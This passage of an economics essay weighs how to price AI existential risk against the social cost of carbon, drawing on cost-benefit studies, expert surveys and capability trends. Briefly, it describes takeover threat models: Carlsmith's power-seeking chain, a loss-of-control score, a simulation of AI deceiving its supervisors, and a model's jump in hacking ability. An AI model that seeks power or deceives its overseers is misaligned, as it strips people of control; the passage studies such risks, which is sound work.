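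The package removes nearly thirty times as much risk per dollar as spending does in Jones's baseline. This mostly explains why the package easily passes the test while the best amount to spend in a corrected model is zero.

### How much risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a society should build AI at all, a question Jones studied earlier in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In their model, a planner who wants the best for everyone chooses between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over all work and the economy grows by 30 percent a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the start. In their main case, the planner should choose the AI future only if that chance is below 0.28 percent.

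They also consider a case in which nobody can stop the technology. The planner would then give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

Both answers depend heavily on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. This is η in the Ramsey formula for discounting, and Growiec and Prettner call it risk aversion. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is:

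| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001%, about 1 in 87,000 |

If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, every doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, so enough growth can make up for an enormous risk. If it is 2, comfortable people gain little from becoming a hundred times richer, and almost no risk is worth taking. When Growiec and Prettner also vary the growth and discount rates, the acceptable risk ranges from about one in a million to 91 percent.

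Economists disagree about which value of η in this range is right. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5. The value of 1.2 that gave a 2 percent discount rate for carbon falls between the first two rows of the table, where the answer drops from 45 percent to less than 1 percent. In climate economics, changing η raises or lowers the carbon price, but here the same change can turn a ban into permission to go ahead.

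### What asteroid defence suggests

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, derives the value of a life from small everyday risks. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) looks instead at US government spending to prevent a different kind of catastrophe, an asteroid strike. By her generous estimate, this spending has totalled $3 billion since 2015. Some of it funded a NASA mission that pushed a harmless asteroid off its path in 2022.

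Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the danger, which would lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 lives saved on average, at a cost of about $750,000 each. Jones's method would value each of those lives at $7.5 million. The economist Joshua Gans reported Chevalier's figure from a conference on the economics of AI, where Jones's paper was central to the debate.

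Americans may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies. Chevalier takes that possibility seriously, but she also suggests that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge and that countries leave the work to one another. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not do this work, and 60 percent wanted it to be a top priority. This suggests that the public does care and that the government spends too little. Similarly, the world's average carbon price is about a tenth of the EPA's estimate of the harm from emissions, but few economists would conclude from this that the EPA's estimate is ten times too high.

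Chevalier's figure is more useful as a forecast of what governments will pay, and they may be less willing to pay to reduce AI risk. Ignoring either asteroids or AI risk saves a country money, but ignoring AI risk could also let it take business from more careful rivals. She notes that the 2026 US budgets kept the money for asteroid defence and cut spending on AI risk.

Gans questions whether money is the main obstacle. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that governments will not do this because AI is too valuable. If so, most of the cost of safety is the value of the AI that people go without, which a research budget does not include. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* makes a similar point about Jones's model. Most proposals for reducing the risk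 would also affect AI development, so it is hard to treat safety as a separate purchase.

### The whole risk and one more unit

Even if Jones's first estimate is correct and the United States should spend 1.8 percent of GDP on AI safety, that figure does not determine how much to tax a company for training its next model.

The social cost of carbon measures the harm from one more tonne of emissions, whereas Jones and the others compare a world that has the risk with a world that has less of it, or none. The equivalent for the brickworks would be to ask what the neighbours would pay for clean air. They might pay $210 when the owner makes seven loads, but the tax has to be $30 a load.

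An equivalent charge for AI would be:

charge = rise in the chance of catastrophe from one more unit × loss if it happens

The loss from the deaths of 330 million Americans is $3.3 quadrillion. None of these papers estimates how much one more model, or one more unit of anything else AI companies produce, would raise the risk.

A regulator also cannot find the correct charge for each model by dividing the total risk equally. Suppose companies train 100 frontier models over the next decade and the total risk is 1 percent. An equal share would be 1 in 10,000 for each model, or $330 billion. But if 99 of the models are harmless and the last one carries the whole risk, the correct charge would be zero for the first 99 and $33 trillion for the last. A tax of $330 billion on each model would then stop companies from training the harmless ones and charge only a hundredth of the correct amount for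 the dangerous one.

The marginal quantity in Jones's condition is the drop in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, which can help a government set a research budget. Jones writes that AI companies' actions involve "huge externalities", but his model has no companies, only a single person who both pays for safety and benefits from it. Lashkari asked what exactly the externalities were.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. His model could be used to estimate how much such a tax should raise. But a tax rate set to raise that sum could be far above or below the harm done by one more chip.

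### From $3.3 billion to $33 trillion

Suppose a regulator did try to price the extra risk from a single model, again counting only 330 million Americans at $10 million each:

| Added chance that everyone dies | Expected loss | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.3 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $33 billion | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $330 billion | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 trillion | $10,000 |
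| 1 in 100 | $33 trillion | $100,000 |

A leading AI company could perhaps pay the charge in the first row and keep operating. The charge in the last row is more than the whole US economy produces in a year, so it would amount to a ban. The $10 million figure also becomes unreliable at that level, because people can't pay more than they have.

Expert estimates span the full range in the table. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Chevalier notes that some experts put the chance of AI causing extinction as low as the odds of an asteroid disaster, which are about 1 in 20,000 a year for a local disaster with mass casualties and 1 in 700,000 for a possible collapse of civilisation.

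The surveys are weak evidence too. Shulman and Thornley mention that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently. All these estimates are for AI as a whole, and the risk that one more model adds is at least as uncertain.

Estimates for carbon vary much less than those for AI. The EPA's highest figure for a tonne is just under three times its lowest, and official US estimates under the last three presidents differ by a factor of about forty. The top and bottom rows of the AI table differ by a factor of 10,000. The EPA's range understates the uncertainty about climate damage because it leaves out most tipping points, but including them would have to widen the range thousands of times to match the AI table's.

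The disagreements about carbon and AI also differ in kind. Much of the range in carbon estimates comes from choices that officials can state openly, such as the discount rate and whether to count harm abroad, and anyone who dislikes a choice can redo the calculation. AI estimates also depend on whose lives are counted, and including all 8 billion people would multiply every loss in the table by about 24. But the main disagreement about AI is how likely the catastrophe is, which officials cannot settle by choosing a convention. Lashkari made the same contrast in his comments on Jones, describing climate change as having more predictable probabilities and more concrete catastrophes.

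### Discounting matters less, until future generations count

The discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon because a tonne emitted today does harm for centuries. It matters less in the AI calculations, which mostly concern a danger within ten or twenty years to people who are already alive. A loss of $1,000 ten years from now is worth $862 today at a discount rate of 1.5 percent and $781 at 2.5 percent, a difference of about a tenth. For a loss a century from now, the value at 1.5 percent is more than two and a half times the value at 2.5 percent.

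Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test even at a discount rate of 7 percent, which would reduce the present value of most climate damage to almost nothing. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent increases the acceptable risk only from 0.22 to 0.28 percent.

If an estimate counts future generations, it depends heavily on the discount rate, because extinction would also eliminate every later century. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth $40 billion today at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $67 billion at 1.5 percent and $1 trillion at 0.1 percent. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. No finite gain could then justify any risk of losing it.

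AI could also change the discount rate. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year, the Ramsey formula with the values used earlier for carbon would give a rate of about 36 percent. At that rate, a loss of $1,000 ten years away would count as only $46 today, and a regulator would give little weight to a catastrophe a decade away. The rate is so high because $1,000 would matter little to people who will soon be very rich. That reasoning doesn't extend to their lives, which, as Jones notes, become more valuable as people get richer. A regulator who raised the discount rate for fast growth would therefore also have to raise the $10 million value placed on a life.

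## Why AI risk has no agreed damage function

Economists can price one more tonne of carbon because they have formulas that estimate the loss at each level of warming. Nobody has an accepted formula of this kind for AI, so a regulator who wanted to charge for one more model could defend almost any figure. But climate economists also started with very little and still argue about their formulas, so AI researchers may be at an earlier stage of the same work.

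### The damage function in DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Its damage function is:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

The damage function is Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T², where Ω is the share of world output that warming destroys in a given year, T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are constants. The results match a ψ₁ of zero and a ψ₂ of about 0.344 percent. The loss is therefore 0.344 × 3² = 3.1 percent of output at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C.

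Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 percentage points come from a survey of published studies. Another 1 percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The two economists added the last half point, based on their own judgement, for effects that nobody has measured reliably. They fitted the curve to estimates for warming of up to 4°C and warn against using it for higher temperatures.

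Other economists' estimates can be much higher than those from DICE, or slightly lower. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) estimates a loss of 10 to 12 percent of GDP at 3°C, more than three times the DICE figure, without counting tipping points. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, cites models that add up the damage sector by sector and find a loss of around 5 percent at 4°C, compared with 5.5 percent on the DICE curve.

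According to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*, Nordhaus first drew the climate damage function as a wiggly line and called the subject "terra incognita". In 1991 he described his estimate of a 1 to 2 percent loss at 3°C of warming as an "informed hunch".

Climate economists also lack a single agreed damage function, but the several they use relate the same quantities, so they can swap one for another to see how much the choice matters. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, replacing an older DICE curve with newer damage functions raised the social cost of carbon from $59 to $80 a tonne.

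### What would go on the axes for AI

Barrage and Nordhaus plot damage against temperature because they assume that damage can be calculated from temperature. For AI, the obvious candidates to replace temperature are training compute and scores on tests of ability.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers another candidate. It scores several aspects of a model's behaviour and multiplies them into a single loss-of-control score. When models were run through long simulated tasks in a closed environment, the score had a correlation of 0.57 with the observed failures, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control, so ability alone would make a poor horizontal axis.

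Harm, the vertical axis of a damage function, is also hard to measure. A failure in a simulation harms nobody, and no one knows how many simulated failures correspond to one real death. Even experts who discuss real harm use rough units. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as examples of a catastrophe. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

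### Cowen's challenge

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen's main criticism of people worried about AI was that they had no model. In a summary posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he wrote that they needed to make a more convincing case. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, Cowen had asked well-informed people for any mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that nobody had built one in about 20 years of debate. He said that people worried about Covid or climate change had models that anyone could inspect and test against data.

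He repeated the complaint in Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), where he urged people worried about AI to submit their arguments to peer review. He added that market prices did not reflect their predictions, and that most superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, did not share their fears. In his view, peer review had worked for climate change by showing that the case for warming was strong and the claim that its costs are rising was "much weaker".

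That last remark weakens the contrast. In climate science, the physics passed Cowen's test most clearly. A damage function estimates the costs, and he thinks the evidence for those is much thinner.

One reply in the forum discussion was that some dangers produce no data in advance. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a tested model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and there was no trend of chimpanzees killing more sloths each century. This explains why a real danger might have no data behind it, but anyone who predicts a disaster could explain a lack of evidence the same way.

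### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt at a calculation was already two years old when Cowen spoke. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives the chance of the whole chain by 2070:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
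|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
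| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5 percent "highly-unstable" and by May 2022 had raised it to over 10 percent. He encourages readers to put in their own numbers. Someone who is now certain that the first step will happen can replace his 65 percent with 100 percent, which raises the original estimate to 7.9 percent.

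He also lists ways the method could mislead. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, which makes the result a minimum for this kind of disaster. On the other hand, most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and he suspects this affects his judgement.

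The chain gives only the chance of one outcome by one date, and none of its steps contains a quantity that a company could raise or lower by one unit, so it isn't a damage function. A regulator's estimate of how much one more AI model would add to the fourth step would be another guess.

### What MTAIR added

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's chain into interactive software, which its team describes in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15 percent, but they disagreed so much that the team did not think an average would be credible.

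The team therefore replaced each single probability with a range based on how far the reviewers differed. Oddly, adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's own figures lowered the median risk from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent.

A smaller example shows what happened in MTAIR's model. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, each with a 50 percent chance, so the chance of both is 25 percent. Now suppose each step's chance is either 10 or 90 percent, and nobody knows which. The chance of disaster is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, with each case equally likely. The median falls to 9 percent, but the mean stays at 25 percent. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, which hardly moved in MTAIR's model.

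This would probably not satisfy Cowen, because all the inputs are opinions. One person who took up the challenge built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse once they can deceive their human supervisors. That person says Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

Cowen's standard is hard to meet for any danger that depends on human decisions. Epidemic models describe infection well but public reaction much less well, and nobody has an equation for whether a government will start a war. But Cowen is right that nobody has tested the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain. The software mainly helps people find the step they disagree about.

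### No model does not mean no danger

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to another of Cowen's arguments, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that society should go ahead. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no model of what the aliens would do, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

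Past cases don't settle how large the risk is, because the estimate depends on which cases one picks. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

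Alexander shows that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, but it doesn't support his own estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction either. He also suggests giving a 50 percent probability to any statement one knows nothing about. That rule gives inconsistent results, since "AI kills everyone", "AI kills half of everyone" and "AI kills nobody" can't all have a 50 percent chance.

His argument matters for pricing. A government that charges nothing because it has no model treats the harm as zero, as US agencies now do with carbon.

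### Newer models and the experts behind them

Researchers have since begun to describe in more detail how AI could cause a disaster. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that most accounts of extinction from AI were vague. Chin mapped several dangers step by step but did not quantify them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. If 50 gangs each make 20 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the yearly damage is $50 million. If AI doubles both the number of attacks and the success rate, the damage rises to $200 million, and AI is responsible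 for the extra $150 million.

The researchers next want to link these quantities to test results. For example, they want to be able to say with 90 percent confidence that a model scoring above a certain level on a benchmark will cause over $1 billion of expected damage a year. That would be a real damage function, relating test scores to dollars. It could also be tested in the way Cowen wants, because if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurred, the researchers would have to revise it.

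Most of the inputs still come from experts because there is little data on harm that AI has caused. Murray and colleagues ask specialists for a likely value and a range for each quantity, then combine thousands of random draws from those ranges. They don't claim the method works for harms that spread slowly through society, such as job losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert opinion and updating it as test results come in. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), researchers have hardly explored the limits of expert opinion in this field.

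Some methods for modeling AI risk come from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to every combination of failures that could cause it. Engineers can fill in much of a reactor's fault tree with the failure rates of pumps and valves, which break often enough for those rates to be measured. Nobody has a comparable rate for how often AI systems deceive their developers.

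Experts disagree widely about existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of this risk. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. AI models asked the same question gave a narrower range of answers, with the middle 90 percent between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Murray and colleagues are exploring using language models as substitute experts, but the models learned from much of the same text, so their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

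Some of these opinions can be checked against events. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but five years without a catastrophe would still be evidence against its estimates.

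### Three problems that people run together

People who say AI has no damage function may mean that the harm would come all at once, that there is no record of smaller harms, or that nobody could learn from the worst outcome. These problems need different remedies.

A sudden harm is the easiest kind to price, because a regulator who knows the odds of triggering it doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion will happen once companies' total compute use reaches some threshold between 0 and 100 units, with every value equally likely. The true damage curve is a step from zero to $1 trillion. The first unit carries a 1 in 100 chance of setting off the disaster, so a regulator could charge $10 billion for it. If the first 50 units cause no harm, the next one carries a 1 in 50 chance, and the charge rises to $20 billion.

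The odds of a catastrophe would normally be estimated from a record of smaller harms, such as the one climate economists have for past heatwaves. Researchers can collect similar data for AI-assisted cybercrime. For loss of control, they mostly have simulations and minor incidents, and it is unclear whether they can learn much about a model that could seize power from one that deletes the wrong files. More research could reduce this problem, especially if dangerous behaviour appears in a mild form first.

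Nobody could learn from human extinction after it happened, because no one would be left to study it. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can work towards that standard partly because investigators learn from each crash. Near misses and simulations can help with extinction risk, but nobody could check their predictions against the actual event.

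### Climate damage is not smooth either

Defenders of the comparison can point out that the smooth curve in DICE may not describe climate damage correctly. If melting ice adds enough fresh water to the North Atlantic, the current that carries warm water to Europe could stop. If the Amazon loses enough trees, it may no longer produce the rain the remaining trees need. Changes like these could start at a temperature that nobody can identify in advance.

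The DICE formula has no jumps, which The Intercept counts among its fatal errors, but a smooth curve can be a reasonable average over jumps whose positions are unknown, just as the charge per unit of compute was. Barrage and Nordhaus treat tipping points in roughly this way when they add one percentage point of loss at 3°C, though that may be far too low.

Economists and climate scientists disagree even about whether some tipping points would do harm. One group of economists calculated that a weaker Atlantic current could raise world income by 0.2 to 1.3 percent, because it would cool Europe while other regions warmed. The climate scientist James Hansen expects a shutdown of the current to cause enormous storms. At 4°C of warming, the DICE curve gives a loss of 5.5 percent of output, while the climate scientist Johan Rockström finds it hard to see how the world could support even a billion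 people.

The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern also object that DICE ignores the effect of warming on economic growth. Their more fundamental objection is that economists can't pretend to know the probabilities of extreme climate events, which is almost exactly the complaint made about AI risk.

### Weitzman's fat tails

Weitzman took this uncertainty furthest. His 2009 argument that a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. In a distribution with a thin tail they shrink very quickly, and in one with a fat tail they shrink slowly:

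| Loss | Chance with a thin tail | Expected loss | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 | $100 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 1 in 10 million | $0.1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion |

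If the tail is thin, most of the total comes from the first row, and an economist can safely ignore the worst cases. But every row adds another $100 billion when the tail is fat, so the total depends on how many rows the table includes.

Weitzman thought that climate risk had a fat tail because scientists have too little data to rule out very strong warming from carbon dioxide. He also assumed that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer. Together, these assumptions made the expected harm unlimited, which would justify giving up almost everything to avoid it. He called this result the dismal theorem.

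Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem works only if people would pay without limit to avoid even the tiniest chance of extinction, and people plainly don't. He also thought that governments could learn as the planet warmed and cut emissions faster if the news was bad. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that losses must have some limit. Once an economist sets one, the amount worth paying to reduce the risk is finite, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more abatement than a fat one. Weitzman accepted that the amount would be finite, but it then depends heavily on where the limit is set.

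These objections are good reasons not to treat the expected harm as infinite, but they do little to show that AI risk is negligible. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers was a 5 percent risk of extinction, which would dominate a cost-benefit analysis even for an economist who rejects the dismal theorem. The researchers' answers also have a fat tail. A minority gave very high estimates, so a regulator who used the survey's mean instead of its median would set a charge more than three times as high.

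### A difference of degree, and one of kind

Sudden harm is at most a difference of degree. Both subjects may have steps, and economists can average over them in the same way.

For misuse of AI, the missing record is also a difference of degree from climate change. Researchers can count cyberattacks, and a first damage function for them would be no worse than Nordhaus's 1991 hunch. For loss of control, the difference is closer to a difference in kind. Climate modellers who extend their estimates from 1°C to 4°C can rely on physics that holds at both temperatures, even if the economics is partly guesswork. AI researchers have no comparable theory connecting the faults of today's systems to the behaviour of much more capable ones.

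As with AI, nobody can learn in time from the worst climate outcomes, but a carbon price doesn't have to include them. The EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne leaves out most tipping points, so a government can charge that much as a minimum while economists argue about the rest. A minimum charge for AI could cover cyberattacks and other harms that researchers can measure, but it would leave out extinction, which is the main reason for comparing AI with carbon. To include it, a regulator would still have to choose a probability between 0 and 70 percent.

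## Sudden capability gains and the time a price needs to work

A regulator who has to guess what to charge will probably guess wrong. That is tolerable with carbon, because governments have decades to notice and correct the mistake, but they may not have that long with AI.

### Why a carbon price can start low

Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and a single year adds little to the total. Since 1850 the world has emitted roughly 2,700 billion tonnes, and it now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so one year's emissions add about 0.02°C. Emissions also change slowly. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and even the lockdowns of 2020 cut global emissions by only about 5 percent.

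Suppose the right tax would cut emissions by a fifth, and governments adopt it ten years late. The world emits an extra 80 billion tonnes and ends up about 0.04°C warmer. At $190 a tonne, that is $15 trillion of harm. But the climate is nearly the same when governments adopt the tax as when they should have, and they can offset some of the delay with a higher rate. A low starting rate also gives companies time to replace their equipment as it wears out.

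Governments have needed years to put emission limits into effect. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits for rich countries, in December 1997. It came into force in February 2005, and its limits applied only from 2008. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it.

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments handed out too many permits, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. It recovered, fell again after the financial crisis, and was below €10 for most of the period from 2012 to 2017. The EU then postponed some permit sales, and in 2019 it began moving surplus permits into a reserve. The price passed €50 in May 2021, sixteen years after the market opened.

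### What accumulates in AI

The risk of losing control of AI depends less on a running total than the risk from climate change does, because a single very capable model could account for most of the AI risk. A company can train such a model in a few months.

AI does have a stock, its computing hardware, but most of it is new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, about half of all capacity is less than nine months old. For carbon dioxide, the last nine months account for about 1 percent of the total.

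Some mistakes also show up sooner with AI. If a new model helps criminals break into banks, the banks may notice within weeks, whereas a mistake about warming can take decades to become obvious. An alert regulator could correct a charge for that kind of harm faster than any government has corrected a carbon price. But the regulator couldn't correct the charge in time if the danger gave no sign before it became a catastrophe.

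### A steady line with a break in it

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, and all were within 2.2 points of the line, which is less than two months of progress.

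A regulator could plan around such regular progress, but the current trend began with a break from an earlier one. Models had been gaining about 6 points a year before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extending the earlier trend in September 2024 would have given a best score of about 146 by November 2026. The actual record that month was 174, and the 28-point error is bigger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

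The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures sped up, and all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools, showed no change of pace, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it and could have missed a change.

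The newest models score above even the faster trend line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The trend for that date was 168, with a 90 percent range of about 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. This could be the start of a steeper trend or just one good result, and it will take several more models to tell.

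### A leap in one skill

A smooth average can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. If nineteen of twenty skills improve by 1 point and the other improves by 15, the average rises by only 1.7.

Something like this may have happened with hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. It completed one long simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

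The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in free use. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

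Little of this is visible on the general index. Claude Fable 5, a same-class model that Anthropic released in June with extra safeguards, was within 0.6 points of the trend.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model fits the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking skills have reached a frightening level. Both can be true, since a skill that improves steadily still becomes dangerous at some point, and a charge based on general ability would not have accounted for that point.

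A charge based on hacking tests would have had a different problem. In June, Epoch counted ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser component, among the tests that could still separate the best models. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the new model's score on it as 100 percent. A regulator relying on that test would have needed a new one within months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

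The main reason to expect faster change is that AI now does some of the work of building AI. Better models speed up research, which produces the next models sooner. Suppose each year's worth of progress makes research 50% faster. The first year's worth takes twelve months, the next takes eight, and the one after that takes a little over five. If nothing slowed this down, an unlimited amount of progress would fit into three years.

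Sceptics expect bottlenecks to keep AI progress closer to its present speed. Factories still have to make the chips, and large experiments take time to run. If such steps take up half of research time, even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the pace.

There are signs that the effect has begun. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a news digest, reports that evaluators think Anthropic's pace has doubled. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, though an intern still needs somebody to choose the problems.

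Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute poll in April and May 2026, the expert panel's median date for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050. The panel was answering a broader question, before the autumn's models came out, but that can explain only part of the gap.

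*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a takeoff, a burst of very fast progress, lasting 18 months in the main case and 36 months in an alternative. Even the longer takeoff would last less than half as long as the Kyoto Protocol took to come into force.

### Learning by waiting

How much this speed matters depends on how people find out that a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people find out by waiting. In its model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

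In the worked example, the technology starts with a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one lowers that chance slightly. It falls to 13 percent after ten such years and 3 percent after forty. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the rest follow over about 40 years.

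A more powerful technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and its distant benefits are so large that a few years' delay barely reduces them. If the technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, the best timetable for its spread lengthens to almost 60 years.

Companies would switch too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax corrects this by charging for the rest:

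tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × damage the company would not bear / (discount rate – growth rate)

Suppose a disaster would do yearly damage worth three times an industry's output, and the company would bear a third of it and others the rest, twice the output. With the example's other figures, the tax in the first year is 0.01 × 0.5 × 2 / (0.04 – 0.026), or 71 percent of output. At the higher growth rate it is 500 percent. The tax then falls gradually as years pass without a disaster, whereas the EPA's estimate for carbon rises from $190 to $310 a tonne.

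Each industry would need its own tax rate. A single rate fails if the industries that endanger the public most have the least to lose themselves. In that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved fairly safe.

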